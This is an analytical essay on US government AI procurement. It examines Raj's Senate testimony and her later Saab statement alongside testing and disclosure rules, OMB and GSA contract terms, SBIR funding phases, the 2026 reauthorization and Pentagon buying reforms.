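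Fei-Fei Li put more weight on disclosure. In her written testimony to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, she called on vendors to report how their systems work, how they collected and labeled their data, what risks they see, and how the government could evaluate the systems. An agency can learn from disclosure whether a company built its model or downloaded it, which is one of Raj's questions and can't easily be settled by a test, but not how the model will perform on the agency's own data.

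Roberts put the training of contracting staff first. He wanted every acquisition professional to learn the technology, the AI market, and the contract terms specific to AI, and he complained that existing law covered only the technology. Most AI training was optional at the time. Raj also called for training, and suggested it bring together officials, industry, and academia. Ghani agreed that training was needed but warned that good courses are expensive and hard to expand because they use real problems and real data.

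Test data and training for procurement officers are much more useful together than apart. An officer who has learned to ask about false alarms still needs images on which to count them. Without training, an office with excellent images might see 100% recall and sign the contract without checking how many false alarms the model raised.

Senator Maggie Hassan asked Roberts about an AI version of FedRAMP, the federal program that vets cloud services once for many agencies. It could spare each office some of this work. Roberts thought it would help, although he said similar security approvals had also caused trouble for his projects. A central office could check security and documentation well enough, but it would have a harder time checking performance, because a model's precision in one place may not hold in another.

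### Federal rules since the hearing

Federal policy has taken up testing much more than Raj's proposals on training data and retraining. The main rules come from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and operations. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the office's director known as M-25-22, replaced the Biden administration's guidance. It covers contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025.

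In his memo, Vought told agencies to test proposed systems before an award "to the greatest extent practicable". Contracts must also let agencies evaluate a system regularly afterwards, for instance every quarter. For its own evaluations, an agency must use data that it has defined itself. The data should resemble what the system handles in use, and the vendor should not have access to it. These requirements are close to what Raj wanted, and stricter than her testimony on keeping the test data secret. But a busy office can still decide that a test before the award isn't practicable, or let the vendor do the later testing under close supervision.

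Vought was mostly concerned with protecting training data. Contracts must bar vendors from training commercial products on an agency's nonpublic data without its consent, but agencies don't have to assemble datasets for contractors or pay for retraining. Vought only encouraged agencies to make vendors monitor performance, meet a standard before releasing a new version, and return to the old version if the new one fails.

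GovWin's *OMB Pressures Agencies Away from Custom Solutions Toward Commercial Offerings* describes another memo, from 2026, that favors commercial products over custom ones. An agency could still buy a commercial model and have the vendor train it on government data. But policy is generally moving toward the off-the-shelf buying that Raj criticized.

The newer rules focus on large language models. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and the budget office followed with a memo that December. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*, agencies must get documents from vendors on how they trained a model and how it scored on accuracy and bias tests. Li had asked for much the same disclosure for other reasons.

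The Pentagon issued contract templates for these rules on October 20, 2026. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, quoted an attachment warning that the information available will depend on how close the contractor is to the model's developer. A reseller may not know how the developer trained the model.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that other agencies use, has added a clause of its own. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to contracts for any kind of AI. By June, the agency had narrowed it to contracts in which a language model processes government data (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, 2026).

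The final version of the GSA clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government may run automated assessments of a language model and stop using it at any time. The contractor has seven days to report a change that makes the model materially less accurate, less safe or more biased. In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) recommended the clause to private buyers because it also lets the customer access and test a replacement model.

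These terms address Raj's complaint about software that keeps changing after the sale, though they protect the buyer from bad updates without funding improvements. They also leave part of the moral hazard in place, because if the government ends a contract over the vendor's failure, the vendor's liability for shutdown costs is capped at 25% of the order's value.

The government also reserved the right to check models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that is hard to turn into a test. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quoted Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, who supported testing for bias but did not know what the phrase meant. A vendor can't prepare for such a test, and an official could use it to reject a model for political reasons.

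The PREPARED for AI Act would have put purchasing rules into law. Peters and Senator Thom Tillis introduced it in June 2024, and Peters's committee approved it the following month. It would have required agencies to assess an AI system's risks before buying it. As introduced, it also banned a few uses, such as inferring people's emotions from their faces. The full Senate never voted on the bill, and it lapsed in January 2025. Memos are easier to undo than laws, and Vought's memo replaced one that was only about six months old.

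### Rights, secrecy and permitted uses

A system can pass every accuracy test and still be one the government shouldn't use. Raj had little to say about this beyond her definition of responsible AI as equal benefit and protection. When Senator Richard Blumenthal asked whether companies should have to tell people when they are dealing with AI, or when AI is helping to make a decision about them, she called such rules "common sense measures" and added that she did not want to stifle innovation. Ghani went further in his answer, saying he wanted people to have some recourse, as when a bank must explain why it refused a loan.

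Raj's written testimony does not discuss bias, civil rights or forbidden uses. This may be because her examples were fires, aircraft and airstrips, where the model isn't judging anyone's eligibility for a loan or a benefit. Her methods would still have been useful here. Suppose a fraud detector is right about 90% of the people it flags. If one group makes up a fifth of those people, the detector could be right about only 70% of that group and 95% of everyone else. Reporting precision for each group would reveal the gap and allow a contract to specify "equal benefit", but it would not settle whether the agency should be scoring those people at all.

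Senator Rand Paul doubted that contracts could restrain the government. He worried about agencies using AI to monitor and suppress speech, and he complained that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, refused to give him even unclassified documents. "How can I contract something when I don't even know what their budget is", he asked. Paul didn't object to better contract rules, but he argued that they don't help when the buyer is the one misbehaving. If the agency and the vendor both want a system that violates people's rights, neither will enforce the term that forbids it.

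A contract can still require a test report that inspectors, courts and congressional committees can demand and that an employee who objects can cite. This reply works best for ordinary agencies, because M-25-22 does not apply to intelligence agencies or to AI that forms part of a national security system, which excludes most of the buyers Paul had in mind. His objection holds for those buyers, and the remedy would have to come from laws and from overseers with access to secret programs. The objection does little to weaken Raj's proposals, because they were designed to protect a buyer from its vendors, not to protect the public from the buyer.

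In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tried to limit how the government could use them. The Defense Department demanded that the company allow their use for "all lawful purposes". After the two sides fell out, the government ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. However, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) reported in September that a deal offering Claude to agencies for $1 per user would run until the end of October. The episode supports Paul's doubts, because a buyer as large as the government can punish a supplier for setting terms. Anthropic had plenty of other customers, but a startup that depends on one or two federal contracts would find it much harder to refuse.

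## Small suppliers and the adoption of AI in defense

A startup that depends on one or two federal contracts needs the next one before its money runs out. To address this, Raj proposed to the Senate, in the fourth of her proposals, that contracts with small companies include milestones leading toward a program of record. She also thought the government was rewarding agencies for the wrong thing. Most of her argument concerned SBIR, the small-business research program that had funded CrowdAI.

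### How SBIR works

Congress created the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) program in 1982. Any agency that spends more than $100 million a year on outside research must set aside 3.2% of that money for small companies. The Defense Department runs the largest SBIR program. The department made 3,161 awards worth $2.3 billion in fiscal year 2023, according to *Small Business Research Programs* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. Those figures, like most official statistics, include a smaller sister program for joint work with universities.

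A project can go through three phases. The amounts below are typical of defense awards and come from the National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026), which Congress required.

1. Phase I pays for a feasibility study, with about $150,000 for up to a year. Roughly one application in five succeeds.
2. Phase II pays for a prototype, with about $1 million over two years.
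3. Phase III is further development or sale. SBIR money stops here, so an agency has to pay from its ordinary budget, or a private customer has to pay.

The attraction of Phase III is the sole-source award, a contract that an agency gives to one company without inviting others to compete. The law treats the company's competition in the earlier phases as sufficient. Phase III awards also have no limit on their value and can go to companies that have outgrown the definition of a small business, according to the law firm Covington's *Digital Force Technologies, Inc* (2025). Raj told the Senate that this rule let companies like hers compete with large prime contractors.

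### The valley of death

Sole-source authority allows an official to buy but doesn't provide the money. The National Academies cite an estimate that it takes about $20 million and five years to bring even a component from proof of concept to a prototype that works in realistic conditions. Software like CrowdAI's probably costs less, but someone in the military still has to find money for it in a budget.

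Raj complained about slow paperwork, saying she had seen contracts take "the better part of a year" after an agency had chosen the company, committed the funds and authorized a sole-source award. A hypothetical startup with staff costs of $200,000 a month would spend $1.8 million on staff during a nine-month wait, more than a typical Phase II award brings in.

Official figures partly support her. Agencies are supposed to issue most SBIR awards within 180 days of the deadline for proposals. GAO found that 20 of 29 agencies did not do so consistently in fiscal year 2020, including 12 within the Defense Department. By 2023, timeliness depended heavily on the kind of solicitation. The Air Force issued 98% of its awards on time when companies could propose their own ideas ("open topics"), but only 36% when it had specified the problem itself. Defense officials told GAO that contracting staff set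 aside time to work only on the open-topic awards. This suggests that an agency can fix much of the delay by assigning people to the work. However, Raj seems to mean Phase III, since she mentions sole-source authority, and these figures cover only the earlier phases.

A startup that can't wait for its own federal contract can become a subcontractor. Raj called this one of the fastest ways to get work, because the prime contractor already has a federal contract. She also called it a "double-edged sword". The startup has to explain its technology to win the job, and the prime contractor may then use the ideas itself. SBIR gives companies some protection for the technical data they produce, but that doesn't help much against a competitor who learned in a meeting that an approach works.

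Raj gave no example of a prime contractor doing this. The National Academies did find that knowledge moves from SBIR companies to prime contractors, and counted it as a success. Other inventors cite patents from defense SBIR funding nearly three times as often as the same companies' other patents. Top defense contractors make nearly 20% of the acquisitions of SBIR-funded companies. A citation doesn't show whether anyone paid for the idea, so these figures are compatible with Raj's worry.

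Small companies can't easily avoid the large prime contractors. Glover (2024), in *Pentagon’s high-tech transition doomed without buy-in from primes*, argued that small companies' technology won't reach the military unless the primes want it. This is plausible for technology that has to fit inside a larger weapon or sensor system. CrowdAI became part of a large contractor.

### Counting awards and counting transitions

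Raj told the committee that over the previous few years the number of SBIR awardees had grown sharply, the awards had shrunk, and fewer projects had gone on to lasting use. She inferred that agencies got credit for how many companies they funded rather than how many reached a program of record.

She was right about the number. The Air Force introduced open topics in 2018, with first awards of only $50,000. The number of Phase I awards it made nearly tripled in a year, to 1,047. CrowdAI benefited from this push by taking part in the Air Force's 2019 pitch events.

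The Air Force made many small Phase I awards, which shrank over time, but its Phase II awards, which fund prototypes, grew in both number and size. The National Academies report that the number of Phase II awards rose from 221 in fiscal year 2018 to 586 in 2023, while inflation-adjusted spending on them rose from $251.6 million to $995.6 million. The average Phase II award therefore grew by about half, from $1.1 million to $1.7 million.

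Nobody can say with confidence whether transitions fell. The main federal contract database has a field for marking a contract as Phase III, but officials don't have to fill it in. GAO judged the Phase III data too unreliable to compare how well different kinds of award lead to sales, and the National Academies found that the Defense Department has no systematic way of tracking transitions.

The National Academies' committee examined what happened to 5,919 companies that won defense SBIR awards between 2012 and 2020. It found that 63% later received other federal funding of at least $1.5 million, and more than half of those got it from the Defense Department. But 85% of the companies with follow-on defense money were doing research, not selling products for use. The committee reported that 15% had procurement contracts, without making clear whether this meant 15% of this group or of all the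 awardees. If it meant the group, only about one awardee in twenty won a procurement contract directly.

This looks bad for SBIR, and it fits Raj's view that too few projects cross the valley. But the data miss a lot, because they record subcontracts poorly and, when a large company buys a small one, list later sales under the buyer's name. CrowdAI reached Project Maven through Saab and then ECS Federal, the kind of transition that would be easy to miss.

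The committee's more encouraging finding is that these companies received $59.2 billion in other defense contracts, against $13.5 billion in SBIR awards. That is over four dollars for every SBIR dollar, and the ratio rose over the period, contrary to what Raj's account would suggest. But the $59.2 billion includes all of the companies' later defense work, whether or not it was related to their SBIR projects, and the data end in 2020, soon after the Air Force's expansion began.

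Some evidence suggests that a single small award doesn't do much. Companies with one or two Phase I awards were only slightly more likely to win other defense contracts than similar research contractors with none, while those with five or more did much better. An agency that spreads its money over as many newcomers as possible may leave most of them with fewer than five. But the companies with five or more may have been better to begin with, in which case giving the others more awards wouldn't help.

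But open topics also brought in companies the military would not otherwise have met. GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2022) found that about 43% of the Air Force's open-topic awardees had never held a federal contract, compared with 14% of its other awardees. GAO also cited a 2021 study that found open-topic awardees were more likely to later win venture capital or other federal contracts. So a large number of awardees doesn't necessarily mean that an agency has lost interest in transitions.

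An agency credited only for transitions, Raj's preferred measure, would have a reason to fund safe projects, including some that would have found a buyer anyway. Congress also gave SBIR several purposes, including stimulating innovation and increasing private sales, but reaching a program of record is not one of them. That goal makes more sense for the Defense Department, which hopes to use what it funds, than for an agency like the National Science Foundation. The government should at least count transitions properly before rewarding anyone for them.

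### Transition milestones

Raj's remedy was to put the transition into the contract. Her model was the Naval Air Warfare Center, a Navy organization that develops and tests aircraft systems, which she said includes transition milestones among its contract milestones. She did not describe any of them. For a wildfire-mapping tool, an invented set might be:

- By month 6, the model passes a test on video from the sensor that the drones will carry.
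- By month 12, a named program office states in writing what performance and price would persuade it to buy.
- By month 18, that office includes the tool in its budget request.

The company can meet only the sensor test on its own. The other two depend on officials, and no contract can require Congress to approve a budget request. The milestones would still be useful because the company would learn early if nobody intends to buy. A startup that learns this in month 12, rather than when the prototype is finished, has a better chance of finding other customers before its money runs out.

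Congress adopted something close to this in 2026, after letting the legal authority for the whole SBIR program expire on September 30, 2025. The Senate Small Business Committee had warned that more than 10,000 small businesses would lose their contracts if the program lapsed. Existing awards continued, but agencies stopped asking for proposals and making new awards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs* (2025). A company that finished Phase I that winter could not start Phase II, however good its work was.

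The Senate passed a renewal on March 3, 2026, and the House followed on March 17, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). President Trump signed it on April 13, extending the program until September 30, 2031. The National Academies had recommended making the program permanent, which would have spared companies future lapses.

The new law created "strategic breakthrough awards" of up to $30 million for companies that have already won a Phase II award. The company must match the award dollar for dollar with private investment or other federal funds. At the Defense Department, a senior acquisition official must also commit to including the technology in the department's multi-year spending plan. This is effectively a transition milestone, and it is stricter than the one Raj asked for because the official must commit before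 the company receives the money.

The awards may be rare. The Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026) gives the limit as 0.5% of an agency's SBIR funds. At 2023 funding levels, that would be less than $15 million a year for the Defense Department, or less than half of one maximum-size award. The matching requirement also favors companies that already have investors over those in most danger.

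The law also provides for training contracting officers in Phase III awards, and the training will cover sole-source awards and SBIR companies' data rights, according to the Navy STP's *Spring 2026 Transitions Newsletter* (2026), from the Navy's program for moving SBIR technology into use. This change is less conspicuous but may help more companies, because sole-source authority is of little use to a startup if the contracting officer doesn't know about it.

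### The statement for Saab

On December 6, 2023, less than three months after the hearing, Raj submitted a statement to the AI Insight Forum on national security, this time as an executive of Saab, Inc. The forum was one of a series that Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer organized to inform senators about AI.

Raj's main proposal on procurement was to give more authority to units close to operations, which know what they need and can adopt it quickly. Her example was the Navy's Task Force 59. Her statement mentioned that CrowdAI had worked with the task force, but not that the unit's founder and first commander, Michael Brasseur, had become Saab, Inc.'s chief strategy officer and led the office in which she worked. Saab's *What Does it Take to Operate at the Forefront of Artificial Intelligence* describes both of Brasseur's roles. Raj was well placed to know how the unit bought technology,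 but she was not a neutral judge of it, and she gave no results.

Local buying has a clear advantage for AI because a unit that flies a particular drone knows which sensor is on it, so it could have avoided the surprise CrowdAI had over the suburban wildfire. But ten units may test similar products in ten ways, and none of them can rely on the others' results. Common test methods would reduce this problem, but requiring units to follow them would take away some of the freedom Raj wanted to give them. Local buying also doesn't close the valley of death, because a commander can pay for a trial but usually can't create a program of record.

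She also suggested "blending" the separate funds that Congress gives the military for research and development and for operations and maintenance. The division suits a truck, which engineers design once and mechanics then maintain, but it suits an AI model poorly because retraining is both maintenance and development. An office may have plenty of money in one account and none in the account that its lawyers say it must use. A single fund would avoid disputes over which account should cover the work.

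But Congress also uses the separate accounts to control spending. Members who vote money to keep existing systems running don't want it spent on a new project they never discussed. A compromise is to combine the money for named software programs and report how much each one spent on new features and on upkeep. Congress had already let the Pentagon try a single budget line for a small number of software programs, starting in fiscal year 2021. Raj's statement did not mention that trial or say what safeguards she would accept.

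Her proposal for "data readiness scorecards" is harder to assess because she doesn't say what they would score. The heading suggests a grade for how prepared an agency's data are, but the text under it repeats her September advice to compile datasets. A useful scorecard would record whether the data cover the sensors now in use, whether experts have checked the labels, and whether the agency has the right to share the data.

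Raj's statement also made recommendations beyond procurement. She warned that concentrating AI development in Silicon Valley created bottlenecks and single points of failure, and she recommended grants for research elsewhere. She cited Upstate New York and Indiana as good examples, and Saab was expanding in both. She also asked for joint research with allies under revised export-control guidelines. American arms export rules restrict sharing military technology with foreigners, even within one company, so Saab, a Swedish firm with an American subsidiary, has an obvious interest in looser rules. The public has an interest too, because allied forces often operate together. However, a model trained on images from a secret sensor may reveal what that sensor can see, and Raj did not discuss how to share such a model safely.

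She ended by predicting that AI would "never fully replace humans" in defense but would help them decide faster, gaining seconds that might save a soldier's life. She did not propose a rule requiring a person to approve any particular decision. Speed can also reduce the human role, because someone with three seconds to accept or reject a machine's recommendation will mostly accept it.

### What changed between the two statements

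| Subject | September 2023, for CrowdAI | December 2023, for Saab |
|---|---|---|
| Government data | Agencies should compile and supply it | Agencies could compile and supply it |
| Retraining | Contracts must include it | Contracts would include it |
| Testing | Needed because vendors exaggerate, and because models change | Needed because models change |
| Who should buy | Many agencies, using common standards | Units close to operations |
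| SBIR and transition milestones | A main proposal | Absent |
| Prime contractors | May take a startup's ideas | No warning; guidelines should protect companies' intellectual property |
| Export controls and allies | Absent | A main proposal |
| AI research outside Silicon Valley | Absent | A main proposal |

Raj's technical advice stayed almost the same, and she repeated her praise of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency nearly word for word. This makes it more believable that she meant the advice and wasn't just promoting a startup's product, although Saab now owned the product and would also profit from retraining contracts.

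Some of the differences come from the audience and format. Senators had asked for views on national security, so allies and export controls were natural subjects, and a short list of "considerations" tends to be worded more softly than testimony. In September she spoke to a committee whose members had worked on renewing SBIR, and she thanked them for it.

Her new employer better explains other changes. Someone outside Saab would be unlikely to use its regions as an example. SBIR had also become less relevant to her work, because a company must be majority-owned by US citizens or permanent residents to win Phase I and II awards. Saab may still have gained an SBIR advantage by buying CrowdAI, because a company that acquires an SBIR firm can receive sole-source Phase III contracts for its technology. She did not repeat her warning about prime contractors, which would have suited a forum on defense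 well but not a statement on a large contractor's letterhead.

None of this shows why Raj made the changes. Saab had already bought CrowdAI when she warned the Senate about prime contractors in September, so joining a large contractor had not by itself stopped her from criticizing them. But she was speaking for a small business then and for Saab in December. The most important omission for policy is her complaint about vendors who promise more than they can deliver. She kept testing on the list but dropped this part of the argument, which was the least comfortable for a company selling to the government.

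In June 2024, Raj spoke again about the move from startup to large contractor on a podcast from the defense software company Second Front. According to the summary of Second Front's *Building AI for Defense* (2024), she discussed the difficulties and opportunities of fitting a small, fast company into an established one, and stressed testing in real conditions and understanding the user.

### The Pentagon's purchasing reforms

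Local buying and transition commitments have made the most progress of the ideas in Raj's two statements. In a July 2025 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth let colonels and Navy captains buy small drones for their own units. This is close to the Task Force 59 model, but it applies only to small drones, not to AI in general. The transition commitments came with the breakthrough awards in the 2026 SBIR law.

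A reorganization in November 2025 partly addressed Raj's proposal on mixed funding. Hegseth put weapons buying under executives who each oversee a portfolio of related programs and have more freedom to move money among them. That helps an office whose project has outgrown its budget, but it doesn't merge the accounts for development and operations, which only Congress can do.
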